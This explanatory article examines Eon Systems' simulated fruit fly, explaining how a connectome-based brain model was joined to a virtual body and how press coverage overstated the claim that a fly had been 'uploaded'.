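# Eon Systems' virtual fruit fly: how it was received and what it means for brain emulation

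## What Eon Systems announced in March 2026

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that aims to copy brains into computers, starting with small animals and ending with people. In March 2026 it released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks, cleans its antennae and eats. A computer model of a real fly's brain wiring steered the simulated body. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that Eon had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views. Neuroscientists accepted that Eon had joined a brain model to a body model, but objected to calling the result an uploaded animal.

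### Neurons, connectomes and the fruit fly

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its branches. The signal passes to other neurons at small junctions called synapses, where the first cell usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire.

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents such a map of the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly, and estimates that the manual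 corrections took about 33 person-years. The project is called FlyWire.

A wiring diagram like this one lists each neuron's partners and counts the contacts between them. It does not give the strength or speed of those contacts, or the chemical conditions that alter their effect, as Muñoz Arias (2026) points out in *The cyborg fly*, a study of two newer fly connectomes.

Geneticists came to rely on the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, for its short life cycle and predictable behaviour, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Neuroscientists value it largely for its small brain. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, far too many to map at present, while a fly's has fewer than 150,000. Yet flies navigate over distances, court mates and form long-term memories. Earlier wiring diagrams of comparable completeness covered much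 smaller nervous systems, those of a roundworm with about 300 neurons and a newly hatched fly larva with about 3,000.

People who build computer copies of brains call them simulations, emulations or uploads, depending on how much of the original they claim to reproduce. A simulation reproduces some features of a system and simplifies or omits the rest. An emulation reproduces the system's causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would, and a whole-brain emulation does this for an entire brain. An upload is an emulation that reproduces a particular individual, not only the typical behaviour of its species.

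The Preserving Hope newsletter essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with two everyday examples. A weather forecast is a simulation because it approximates the atmosphere and goes wrong when extended too many days ahead. A program that runs old Nintendo games on a laptop is an emulator because it recreates the logic of the console's hardware, so the games behave as they did on the original machine. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a program would have to recreate to emulate a brain.

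### Three announcements in four days

Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, posted the video on X on 7 March 2026, at 09:41 UTC according to the identification number of the post, which is linked in the blog entry *Eon Systems Demonstrates Full Brain Emulation Controlling a Simulated Body* (2026). He called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". An essay in his newsletter, *The Innermost Loop*, accompanied it. By 8 March a reader had copied the essay's ending to a mailing list under the heading "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload" (Clark, 2026, *The First whole-brain emulation*), so Andregg was not the only source of the word "upload".

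In that ending, Wissner-Gross told readers that they were watching a copy of a biological brain making a body move, not an animation or a controller that had learned to mimic a fly by trial and error. In the excerpt that the website Human Progress reprinted, he also credited the published work behind the demonstration: an existing whole-brain model, the simulated fly body NeuroMechFly and a study of how flies coordinate their body parts.

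The chief executive's thread, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), followed on 8 March. Andregg listed the four things that went into the simulated brain: the graph of connections, the number of synapses in each connection, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple model of how a neuron fires. "It's crazy that this worked," he wrote. He gave two caveats. The FlyWire scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the neurons that run to the muscles and instead connected known command signals to the simulated body. The model also has no plasticity, the changes in connections that underlie learning, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. He still called it "a real uploaded animal" and said Eon took seriously the possibility that it has experiences.

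Andregg's thread also credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That number predates the video and measures a brain model without a body, though readers could easily take it for a score of the fly in the video. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) compared 164 of the model's predictions with laboratory results, and 91% agreed. The predictions included which neurons respond to sugar and which make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Many were easy to get right because most of the cell types in one large experiment did nothing. Without that experiment, 84% agreed.

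Wissner-Gross's essay gave the accuracy as 95%. That figure probably comes from the large experiment alone, in which the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. Neither figure measures how closely the embodied fly behaves like a living one.

On 10 March the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which was much more careful than the posts on X. The team called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and the project an "integration of previously published components". They described at length what the model lacks and warned against reading it as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. They used the word "uploads" once, in a sentence about a planned document on standards, and never applied it to the fly. But when a reporter for The Verge asked Andregg whether he stood by his claim, he said yes, according to *No,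 this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

### What the video shows

On the left half of the screen, a computer-drawn fly walks around a sandy arena where slices of banana stand for food. It follows taste cues that the viewer cannot see. Virtual dust gathers on it, so it stops, grooms itself with its front legs and walks on. When it reaches the food, it begins to eat. On the right half, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation".

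The flickering on the right and the movements of the fly on the left come from two different brain models, as Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains. (The foundation promotes brain emulation research, so it is not hostile to the goal.) The lights come from a model of the fly's visual system, while the commands to the body come from the whole-brain model of Shiu and colleagues. Most viewers would take the lights for the activity that moves the fly, which is largely a mistake. In its technical account, Eon Systems described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" for the time being, because it had little influence on what the fly did.

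The brain model also controls less of the movement than the picture suggests. It sends commands such as "walk", "turn" or "groom", and ready-made software in the body model converts these into leg movements.

The fly in the video does not fly or show escape behaviour. Eon's team had found that signs of an approaching object activate escape neurons in the brain model, but had not yet built that behaviour into the body.

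### The company and its aim

Eon is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that commits to a public purpose alongside profit. The technology company Protocol Labs led its seed round, which raised $3.5 million according to Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's investors. Andregg previously co-founded Halcyon Molecular, which worked on electron microscopy and DNA sequencing, and Fathom Radiant, which worked on optical computers. Wissner-Gross is a co-founder and founding advisor.

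Philip Shiu, who now leads Eon's work on emulation, was the first author of the 2024 brain model, which he developed at the University of California, Berkeley. The published model was the work of a large academic collaboration, not of Eon. The technical account credits the embodied fly to Shiu, Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth and Alexis Pomares.

Eon Systems' homepage lists among its advisers the geneticist George Church, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, the economist Robin Hanson and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg. Hanson and Sandberg have both written at length about what brain emulation would involve.

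The fly is a first step towards emulating human brains, with a mouse brain planned in between. The title of Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, which is also the company's slogan, ties the project to AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In his thread, Andregg said he expects such AI to arrive, and that by default a few laboratories will build opaque systems while everyone else hopes the systems share human values. An uploaded person, he argued, would retain those values and could run fast enough to keep up. He said emulation could also be used to treat brain diseases and to find out what "intelligence algorithms" evolution has produced.

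Eon Systems projected on another version of its homepage, *Upload the Human*, that a human upload would cost $7 million in the second year of its plan and $100,000 in the sixth. Eon also claimed there that all the fly's behaviours emerged "from the connectome alone", with no hand-coding and no machine learning. In its technical account, however, the team wrote that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the software that moves the legs learned to walk by imitating real flies.

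### Why the neuron counts differ

Reports on the fly give at least four figures for the size of its brain. The figures trace back to two versions of the same map.

| Figure | What it counts | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125,000 | The neurons in the 2024 brain model, as a round number | Shiu and colleagues in their abstract; Wissner-Gross |
| 127,400 | The same neurons, exactly: all those that had passed correction in FlyWire version 630 | Shiu and colleagues in their methods |
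| 139,255 | All corrected neurons in the later FlyWire version 783 | Dorkenwald and colleagues; Eon's *Upload the Human* |
| About 140,000 | The version 783 figure, rounded up | Eon's technical account |

The mismatch between the two *Nature* papers, both published on 2 October 2024, arose because FlyWire's contributors kept correcting the map while other researchers were already using it. Shiu and colleagues had built their model on the earlier version, which has nearly 12,000 fewer neurons than the later one.

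In its technical account, Eon attributes about 140,000 neurons to the model of Shiu and colleagues, who modelled 127,400. The company may have moved the model to the newer map before giving it a body, or it may have quoted the size of the map as the size of the model. Eon did not specify the version. A day after the technical account came out, Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, still used the older figure of "over 125,000 neurons".

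The usual figure of 50 million synapses also excludes many that were detected. Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 54.5 million synapses between corrected neurons, but their software had detected about 130 million in the whole brain. Many of the others sit on fine twigs that nobody had yet joined to a neuron, so a model of this kind uses fewer than half of the detected synapses.

Neuron counts above 150,000 come from other animals. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports 166,691 neurons for a male fly because its map includes the ventral nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord), which Eon's fly lacks.

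### What Eon has published since

Eon released the demonstration without a scientific paper, and by early December 2026 there was no known paper by Eon on the embodied fly. Muñoz Arias reviewed attempts to give connectomes a body in a paper dated 25 November 2026. He listed Eon's fly as "a company demonstration" and cited the company's web page for it.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had published the code for its brain model on GitHub, but that this was based on the model already published in 2024. The new code connecting the brain to the body was not included. Without it, outsiders cannot check how the team translated the firing of particular neurons into movement, and that translation was Eon's main contribution.

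In its technical account, Eon Systems also promised a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is, to be released in the "medium-term future" after outside comment. It would have been useful because the argument is largely about what "upload" means, but it had not appeared by early December either. Meanwhile, academic groups have built their own embodied flies, some using the newer maps that include the nerve cord.

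## How the virtual fly worked

Eon's fly runs on three models that other researchers had already published, one each of the fly's brain, visual system and body. Eon's team wrote the code that passes signals between them.

### The brain model

Shiu and colleagues built the brain model from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are among the simplest model neurons that still behave roughly like real ones. Signals from other neurons push each neuron's voltage up or down, and when the signals stop, the voltage drifts back to a resting level, which is the "leak". If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, signals the neurons it connects to, and returns to the resting level.

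All the model's neurons follow this rule with identical settings. Real neurons differ in shape, size and chemistry, but the model neurons differ only in their connections. The strength of a connection is its synapse count in the FlyWire map multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole brain. A neuron with 40 synapses onto another therefore has twice the effect on it as a neuron with 20.

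A connection also needs a sign, because some neurons excite their partners and others inhibit them. The sign depends largely on the neurotransmitter, the chemical that a neuron releases at its synapses. Nobody has measured this for every cell in the map, so Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts it from how the synapses look in the electron microscope images. If the software assigned more than half of a neuron's output sites to GABA or glutamate, they treated the neuron as inhibitory. They treated all the others as excitatory, including the roughly 7% that probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which the model handles less well.

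How the model treats glutamate matters because about 24% of the neurons probably release it, and in flies it can either excite or inhibit other neurons. Bitter tastes suppress the feeding response in living flies, but they stopped doing so in the model when the team reran it with glutamate set to excite neurons.

The constant is 0.275 millivolts (mV) per synapse. The team tuned only this number and took the other settings from earlier measurements and models. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis when a fly starts to eat. Eon's fly also feeds through MN9, so its feeding relies on the circuit that the team used for tuning. The team did not use the grooming circuit to tune the model.

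The exact value of the constant matters little. When the team raised or lowered it by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, at least 90% of the model's predictions stayed the same.

No part of this model was trained on behavioural data. In his newsletter post *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) discusses it under the heading "YOLO sims". He describes it as the most minimal way to turn a connectome into a simulation, because it skips the step where other modellers fit unknown values to data.

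Shiu and colleagues also set the resting firing rate of every neuron to zero, so no neuron fires until something stimulates the model. Anything Eon's fly does must therefore begin with a signal that Eon's code feeds in.

### How many inputs make a neuron fire

Two quantities describe each model neuron at any moment: its voltage *v*, and an input variable *g* that holds the combined effect of recent signals. Shiu and colleagues used these equations:

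```
dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T
dg/dt = −g / τ
g  →  g + w      each time a connected neuron fires
```

V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 mV. T is 20 milliseconds (ms) and sets how slowly the voltage responds. τ is 5 ms and sets how quickly the input fades. The weight w is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses in the connection, and is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. A signal takes 1.8 ms to arrive, and a neuron that has just fired cannot respond for 2.2 ms.

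The threshold is −45 mV, so inputs must raise a resting neuron by 7 mV to make it fire. With these equations, that takes about 162 synapses active at the same moment, although dividing 7 mV by 0.275 mV per synapse would suggest 26.

The reason is that a signal adds 0.275 mV to *g*, not to the voltage itself. The voltage then begins to climb towards the level set by *g*, but *g* fades before the voltage gets there. If a single burst of signals raises *g* from zero to a value g₀, the solution of the equations is

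```
v − V_rest = (g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))
```

with the time *t* in milliseconds. This rise peaks after about 9.2 ms, at 15.7% of g₀. One synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most 0.0433 mV, and 7 ÷ 0.0433 is about 162.

Far fewer synapses are enough when the signals keep coming. *g* then settles around an average equal to the number of synapses × 0.275 mV × the firing rate × 0.005 seconds. If the sending neurons fire 100 times a second, each synapse contributes about 0.14 mV, so 51 synapses keep the average just above 7 mV. At 200 times a second, 26 synapses are enough.

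These counts assume that a neuron receives only steady excitation. The simulated sensory signals arrive at irregular intervals, so a neuron with slightly fewer active synapses will still fire occasionally. Inhibitory signals raise the number of active synapses required.

### The 15-millisecond loop

Eon Systems ran the brain model and the body model in turns, each for 15 ms of simulated time. One turn has four steps:

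1. Something happens to the virtual body, such as a leg touching sugar, and Eon's code makes the matching sensory neurons in the brain model fire.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome over the next 15 ms.
3. The code reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as how fast to walk.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 ms in a physics simulation. This changes what the fly senses, and the next turn begins.

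Each turn covers 15 ms of the fly's life, so one second takes about 67 turns. Eon's team cautioned that 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours, though a walking step in the published body model lasts much longer, at 135 ms. The calculation runs much slower than real time. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of brain activity after stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons. At that speed, simulating the brain for a single turn would take 4.5 seconds.

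The most important inputs in the video are taste and touch. When the virtual fly's leg or proboscis touches something sweet, the code activates the sugar-sensing neurons, which can make the fly slow down, turn or feed. The code can also activate bitter-sensing neurons for unpleasant tastes. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.

The connectome contains these sensory neurons, but it does not show how fast they should fire in response to a given amount of sugar or dust, so Eon's team had to choose those rates.

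### The visual model and why it was "decorative"

A separate model handles vision. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 64 neuron types from the pathways that a fly uses to see motion. They fixed the wiring according to the connectome, then used deep learning to adjust the properties of the neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion. The visual model is therefore trained, unlike the brain model. Shiu and colleagues mention 734 free parameters for one network trained this way, compared with the single constant in their own model.

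Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), who made the virtual body, had already connected it to this visual model in *NeuroMechFly v2*. They placed a camera in each of the body's eyes, reduced each image to 721 points, about as many as a fly's eye has facets, and fed these points into the visual model. Eon kept this arrangement and copied the resulting activity into the corresponding neurons of the brain model.

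The team called this activity somewhat "decorative" because the behaviours in the video depend on taste and touch, and Eon had not yet given the body any that depend on sight.

The same visual model can steer the same body through a more direct connection. Wang-Chen and colleagues added an object detector that used the model's output to locate a second virtual fly. They turned that location into a steering command and had the first fly follow the second. They used no model of the rest of the brain, and the detector took the place of everything between the visual system and the steering command.

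### Reading commands from a few neurons

A living fly's brain controls the legs through descending neurons, which run from the brain down to the ventral nerve cord. There are more than 1,000 of them. Eon's team read only a handful, picking ones that earlier experiments had linked to particular behaviours:

| Behaviour | Neurons that Eon read |
|---|---|
| Steering | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Forward speed | oDN1 |
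| Cleaning the antennae | Antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 |
| Feeding | Proboscis motor neurons, specifically MN9 |

The team also experimented with a few other neurons, including a descending neuron called the giant fibre. They mentioned escape and walking backwards as further behaviours to control, but neither appears in the video.

MN9 is the only motor neuron in this table, so it acts on a muscle directly, without going through the nerve cord. The FlyWire map covers the whole route from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9, which is one reason Shiu and colleagues chose feeding as their main test. Of the behaviours in the video, feeding is the one whose path from sensation to movement the map covers most fully.

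Even so, the map does not extend to the movement itself. MN9 is one of 16 motor neurons that control the proboscis, and it lifts only one segment. The published version of NeuroMechFly had no feeding behaviour, although its design allowed for one. Eon presumably added the proboscis movement, but its account does not include details of how.

For the other behaviours, the team had to decide how much a given firing rate should change what the body does. The connectome doesn't show, for example, how much more sharply the fly should turn if DNa02 doubles its firing rate. Eon's team wrote that such links can be "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand", and that it had used this method. The team suggested that recording from descending neurons in living flies could eventually replace these guesses with measurements.

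Because the resting rate in the model is zero, oDN1 fires only if some input reaches it. Eon did not explain what keeps the fly walking forward when it tastes nothing, and tasting sugar tends to slow a fly down.

### The body and its ready-made movements

Wang-Chen and colleagues at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, based the shape of NeuroMechFly on an X-ray scan of a real fruit fly. According to Eon, the body has 87 independent joints. A physics engine called MuJoCo calculates how the parts move when forces act on them and when the feet touch the ground. The feet can stick to surfaces, as a fly's feet do, so the model can climb walls.

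A body with that many joints needs a controller, software that turns a simple command such as "walk forward" into movements of individual joints. Wang-Chen and colleagues recorded a real fly walking in a straight line through a small chamber. They divided 0.3 seconds of the recording into 16 single steps and dropped seven that ended too far from where they started to form a repeating cycle. They combined the other nine into 30 possible walking patterns and kept the one that carried the model furthest forward with the least sideways drift. That pattern uses one step each for the front, middle and hind legs, mirrored for the other side of the body.

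Six linked oscillators, one for each leg, play these steps back in the right order. They keep the legs in a tripod gait, in which three legs swing while the other three stay on the ground. On rough terrain, two added rules adjust a leg's movement to free it if it sinks into a gap or hits an obstacle. The model can therefore recover from a stumble without instructions from a brain.

A user steers the fly with two numbers, one for each side of the body. The size of each number sets how far the legs on that side swing, and its sign sets whether they step forwards or backwards. With 1.2 on the right and 0.4 on the left, the right legs take longer strides and the fly curves to the left. With a negative number on one side, the fly turns on the spot.

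Accounts of how Eon used this software differ. Eon's team wrote that it had slightly modified the NeuroMechFly controllers, and that these had been trained to walk like a fly through imitation learning, which adjusts a program until its output matches recorded examples. But the published walking controller was not trained this way. It replays recorded steps according to rules its makers wrote, and *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg et al., 2025) calls it "heuristically designed". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had joined the parts together using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward.

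Eon may have trained a new controller, or it may have used "trained" loosely for a system that copies the steps of real flies. The code that joins brain and body would show which, but Eon has not released it. Either way, the coordination of the six legs does not come from the connectome, which is why critics asked whether replacing the brain with a different network would have produced much the same video.

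### The missing nerve cord

In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord coordinates the legs. Its roughly 15,000 neurons receive commands from the descending neurons and drive the muscles. Eon simulated none of the cord's neurons and used the controller instead. The FlyWire scan ends at the neck, so the map contains only the upper part of each descending neuron and none of the cells it would contact further down.

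The nerve cord also sends signals back up to the brain about what the legs are doing. Wang-Chen and colleagues tested the value of such signals in a task where the virtual fly had to follow a target. They used readings from the leg joints and feet to keep the fly's head level. On rough ground, the fly usually kept up with its target with this correction and usually lost track of it without it. Eon did not mention signals about leg position or movement when it described the brain model's inputs.

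A newer map could fill part of this gap. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a male fly connectome that lets researchers trace a command from the brain through the nerve cord towards the muscles. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer" for simulations for this reason. Eon's team had named the nerve cord as a useful extension in March, about six months before the map came out.

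The team defended its shortcut by comparing the fly to a car. Someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where a car will go without simulating every combustion in the engine. In the same way, a few descending neurons can serve as the controls while other software handles the legs.

The comparison is fair for predicting the fly's route, but it leaves out a good deal. A car has only a few controls, and its makers know exactly what each one does. A fly's descending neurons work in groups, and some of them recruit many others, as the team acknowledged in the same account. Eon had to set the links by hand because it is mostly unknown how strongly each neuron affects the legs. The comparison also suggests that the nerve cord could be swapped like an engine without changing the journey, but a company that wants to copy an animal has to copy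 its nerve cord too.

### One episode, from dust to grooming

The grooming scene in the video shows how the work divides between the connectome, Eon's choices and the controller.

| What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Virtual dust builds up on the fly | A rule in the virtual world |
| The dust makes touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae fire | A hand-set mapping |
| Activity spreads to the antennal descending neurons | The wiring map, together with the neuron equations |
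| Firing in those neurons becomes the command "groom" | A hand-set mapping |
| The front legs brush the antennae | A ready-made controller and the physics engine |
| The fly stops grooming and walks on | Not explained by Eon |

Eon's team relied on earlier findings to decide which neurons to connect in the hand-set mappings in the table. Biologists had already shown that the touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae set off grooming, and that activating the antennal descending neurons is enough to make a fly groom. But the team had to guess the numbers, such as how fast the sensory neurons should fire for a given amount of dust.

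Those numbers can determine whether a downstream neuron fires. In the connectome, a group of touch-sensitive neurons called JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto a neuron called aBN1, which in turn excites the antennal descending neurons. By the earlier arithmetic, a single burst through all 103 synapses would raise aBN1 by about 4.5 mV, too little to make it fire. Steady firing at 100 times a second would give an average drive of about 14 mV, twice what aBN1 needs, so the minimum rate needed is about 50 times a second. If Eon had set the rate well below that, aBN1 would rarely have fired in response to this input alone.

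The connections in the middle of the chain affect which signals get through, as a second group of antennal neurons, JO-F, shows. JO-F neurons make 78 synapses onto aBN1, which should also be enough to make it fire if they fire 100 times a second. But when Shiu and colleagues ran the whole model, JO-F neurons barely activated aBN1. They also excite three other neurons that inhibit aBN1, and when the team silenced those three in the model, JO-F neurons could activate it. The team then stimulated both groups of antennal neurons in living flies and found the same difference, with aBN1 responding strongly to JO-CE but not to JO-F. The difference in the model followed from the map and the signs of the connections, without anyone having written it in.

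The connectome's part in the movement ends once the descending neurons fire. According to Eon, controllers trained to mimic particular behaviours of real flies then set the path of the front legs and the rhythm of their strokes.

The fly in the video also stops walking to groom. This could be because activity in the brain model suppresses the forward-speed neuron, or because Eon's code gives grooming priority over walking. In the first case, the switch between behaviours would come from the connectome, which would be a more interesting result than the connectome triggering a single behaviour. It is unclear from Eon's account which explanation is correct.

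## How the press and social media described it

Eon published its technical account three days after the video. By then the claim that a company had uploaded a fly had spread across X and reached news sites. Several outlets that covered the fly after the account came out still relied on the company's first posts and left out the limits its engineers had described.

### How the claim spread

Robert Hart reported in The Verge article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* that AI-focused accounts on X and Reddit shared the clips and repeated the captions as fact. Some famous people joined in. Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote "wow". Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to extend his life, wrote "this is amazing". Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, wrote "this is a living being…online".

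Musk and Johnson drew attention to the clip and its caption but made no factual claim. Diamandis made one that was close to the company's own. Andregg had written in his thread that people who build this technology must care about "the beings you create with it", and that Eon wanted to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box".

Wissner-Gross also promoted the fly in interviews. On 9 March he appeared on the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), he told the hosts that Eon was raising money for its work on mice and eventually humans, and that he expected people to be able to move their minds to the cloud in five to ten years. The summary gives the company's name as "Eoghan Systems", probably because software transcribed the interview.

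Sites that Hart called "content farms" then repackaged the posts as news of the first brain upload and asked whether humans were next. On 10 March, Torre News presented the upload as fact in its headline, *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’* (2026), although the article attributed the claim to a startup. Barrientos (2026), in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, wrote that the fly walks and grooms "exactly like its biological counterpart", but Eon has published no comparison of its fly's movements with those of a living fly.

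The entertainment site We Got This Covered also presented the upload as fact and collected alarmed reactions from X. One person compared the news to *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. Another asked why nobody was "freaking out". Digital fly brains went viral again in September 2026, this time for playing *Doom* and *Minecraft* (Ferreira, 2026, *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*).

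### Futurism's Matrix headline

Futurism, a technology news site, covered the fly under the headline *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. In the article, Victor Tangermann wrote more carefully that a company "claims to have" simulated the neurons of a fly's brain and let the result roam in "a Matrix-like virtual environment". The headline referred to the company as "researchers", presented its claim as fact and called the simulation an upload.

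Futurism put the words "Fly Neo" above its headline, a reference to the hero of the 1999 film *The Matrix*. In the film, machines keep people in pods and feed their brains a simulated world, which most of them take for reality. A reader who knows the film will probably picture a fly that already had a mind and now lives in a false world without knowing it.

Eon did not transfer a fly's mind into a computer. The fly in the FlyWire map died before anyone imaged its brain, and the map records the brain's wiring but none of its activity. Viewers also see a much richer simulated world than the model responds to, because what the virtual fly "sees" hardly affects its behaviour.

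The comparison also confuses uploading a brain with simulating its surroundings. The people in the film keep their biological brains, and only their surroundings are simulated. In Eon's demonstration, the brain, the body and the surroundings are all computer models. The film is closer to the demonstration in how the brain and its surroundings interact. The simulated surroundings send signals to the brain model, whose commands move the body and so change the next signals.

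Tangermann gave readers some reasons for caution. He pointed out that a mouse brain has more than 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and wrote that the company had "tons of work to do". But he quoted no outside scientist, only Wissner-Gross's essay and the abstract of the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues. He did not mention that the virtual fly cannot form memories, that the map stops at the neck or that ready-made software moves the legs.

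All of that was already public when the article appeared. ISPR Presence News, a site about the feeling of being present in virtual environments, reprinted the article and gave its date as 15 March 2026. Eon Systems had published its technical account on 10 March, and Andregg had mentioned the missing body scan and the lack of long-term memory on 8 March.

The reprint has a slightly different title, *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix*. The words "model of" remove the suggestion that the brain itself went into the computer, though "upload" and "Matrix" remain. The site reproduced Futurism's headline below its own title, and it matches the headline on Futurism's page, so there is no sign that Futurism changed it after publication.

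Tangermann also repeated a comparison from Wissner-Gross's essay but introduced a mistake. He wrote that DeepMind researchers had "modeled the neural pathways of a fruit fly" in a 2025 paper, apparently the whole-body simulation by Vaxenburg and colleagues. Vaxenburg's team modelled a fly's body and trained artificial networks to control it. They did not model the fly's own neural pathways, which was the contrast Wissner-Gross had been trying to draw.

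### What happened to the 95% figure

According to Tangermann, the 2024 team found that its model "predicted the motor behavior of the simulated fly with a 95 percent accuracy". This cannot be right, because the 2024 model had no simulated body whose behaviour it could predict.

The sentence probably comes from Wissner-Gross's essay, which General_Effort excerpted on the discussion site Lemmy as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Wissner-Gross wrote that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" and immediately added that it was "disembodied". Tangermann seems to have inserted "of the simulated fly", which made a result about the old brain model look like a score for something much closer to the fly in the video.

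The phrase "motor behavior" was already too broad. Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which neurons in the brain's feeding region would make a motor neuron fire, then activated neurons with light in living flies and watched how the flies behaved. The 95% probably refers to this experiment, which tested a feeding response, not walking or steering.

Gizmodo changed the meaning of the figure again. In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Wright attributed it to Eon and described "an AI algorithm" that matches the firing of virtual neurons to those in a real fly brain with 95% accuracy. The brain model is not an AI algorithm in the usual sense, because nobody trained it. Shiu and colleagues also did not show that 95% of its neurons fire as they do in a living fly, which would be a far stronger result than the one they reported.

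Andregg had made a similar mistake before either journalist by crediting the uploaded fly with the brain model's 91% figure. Hart, who studied animal behaviour for much of his master's degree, wrote that he had thought about the number for a while and still did not know what it was supposed to mean.

### How other outlets compared

Some outlets took more care than Futurism, but they noticed different problems.

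The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, kept the word "claims" in its headline and never called the fly an upload. Its short report contains no outside opinion, but it mentions the unreleased code for joining brain and body, which most of the others left out. The FlyWire project mapped the fly's wiring, but The Decoder, citing Wissner-Gross, wrote that the startup had done so.

Cointelegraph, which mainly covers cryptocurrency, put "upload" in quotation marks. It reported that Eon had used an "off-the-shelf" body instead of scanning the fly's, and that the virtual fly cannot form memories. It also quoted a post by Chomba Bupe, a technology entrepreneur, who called the work "brilliant" but argued that running a simplified model of an animal is "basic simulation" and that uploading would mean capturing everything about its mind. But Cointelegraph confused the connectome with a computational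 model of the fly's "mind".

Wright's article appeared in Gizmodo in April, with a question as its headline and the answer "We're not holding our breath" as its subheading. He interviewed the neuroscientist Karl Friston and cited an argument by another neuroscientist, Anil Seth, mainly to dispute that a simulated brain would be conscious. Neither commented on how Eon's fly worked, so a reader could come away sceptical about uploading humans but still believe that the wiring map alone moved the fly.

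Hart did the most reporting. He asked Andregg for details, consulted three researchers and two philosophers, and took their criticisms back to Andregg. He was a little harsh in saying that the only evidence at first was two short videos, because Wissner-Gross's essay had named the published models behind the fly. But the earlier papers on those models could not show how Eon had joined them, and Hart was right that Eon had not provided a detailed method for that.

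| Report | How the fly is described | Outside voices | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann, Futurism | "Upload" in the headline, "claims to have" simulated in the text | None | The much larger size of a mouse brain |
| The Decoder | "Full brain emulation", as a claim | None | Unreleased code for joining brain and body |
| Cointelegraph | "Upload", in quotation marks | A technology entrepreneur's post | No scan of the body, no memory |
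| Wright, Gizmodo | "AI-simulated brain", an early and imperfect form of uploading in Eon's view | One neuroscientist interviewed, another cited | Doubts about consciousness and the timetable for a mouse |
| Hart, The Verge | "Not a fly uploaded to a computer" | Three researchers, two philosophers | No paper, few details of the method, an unexplained accuracy figure |

Other sites appear to have worked from Futurism's article. The cryptocurrency site ForkLog published *Researchers Upload Simulated Fly Brain into a ‘Matrix’* (2026) on 17 March, two days after Futurism. Tangermann had described the fly drinking from "a small bowl" in a "simulated sandbox", and ForkLog described it drinking from "a small dish" in a simulated "sandbox". Eon, however, described the food as slices of banana. ForkLog improved on Futurism's headline by adding "simulated" and putting "Matrix" in quotation marks.

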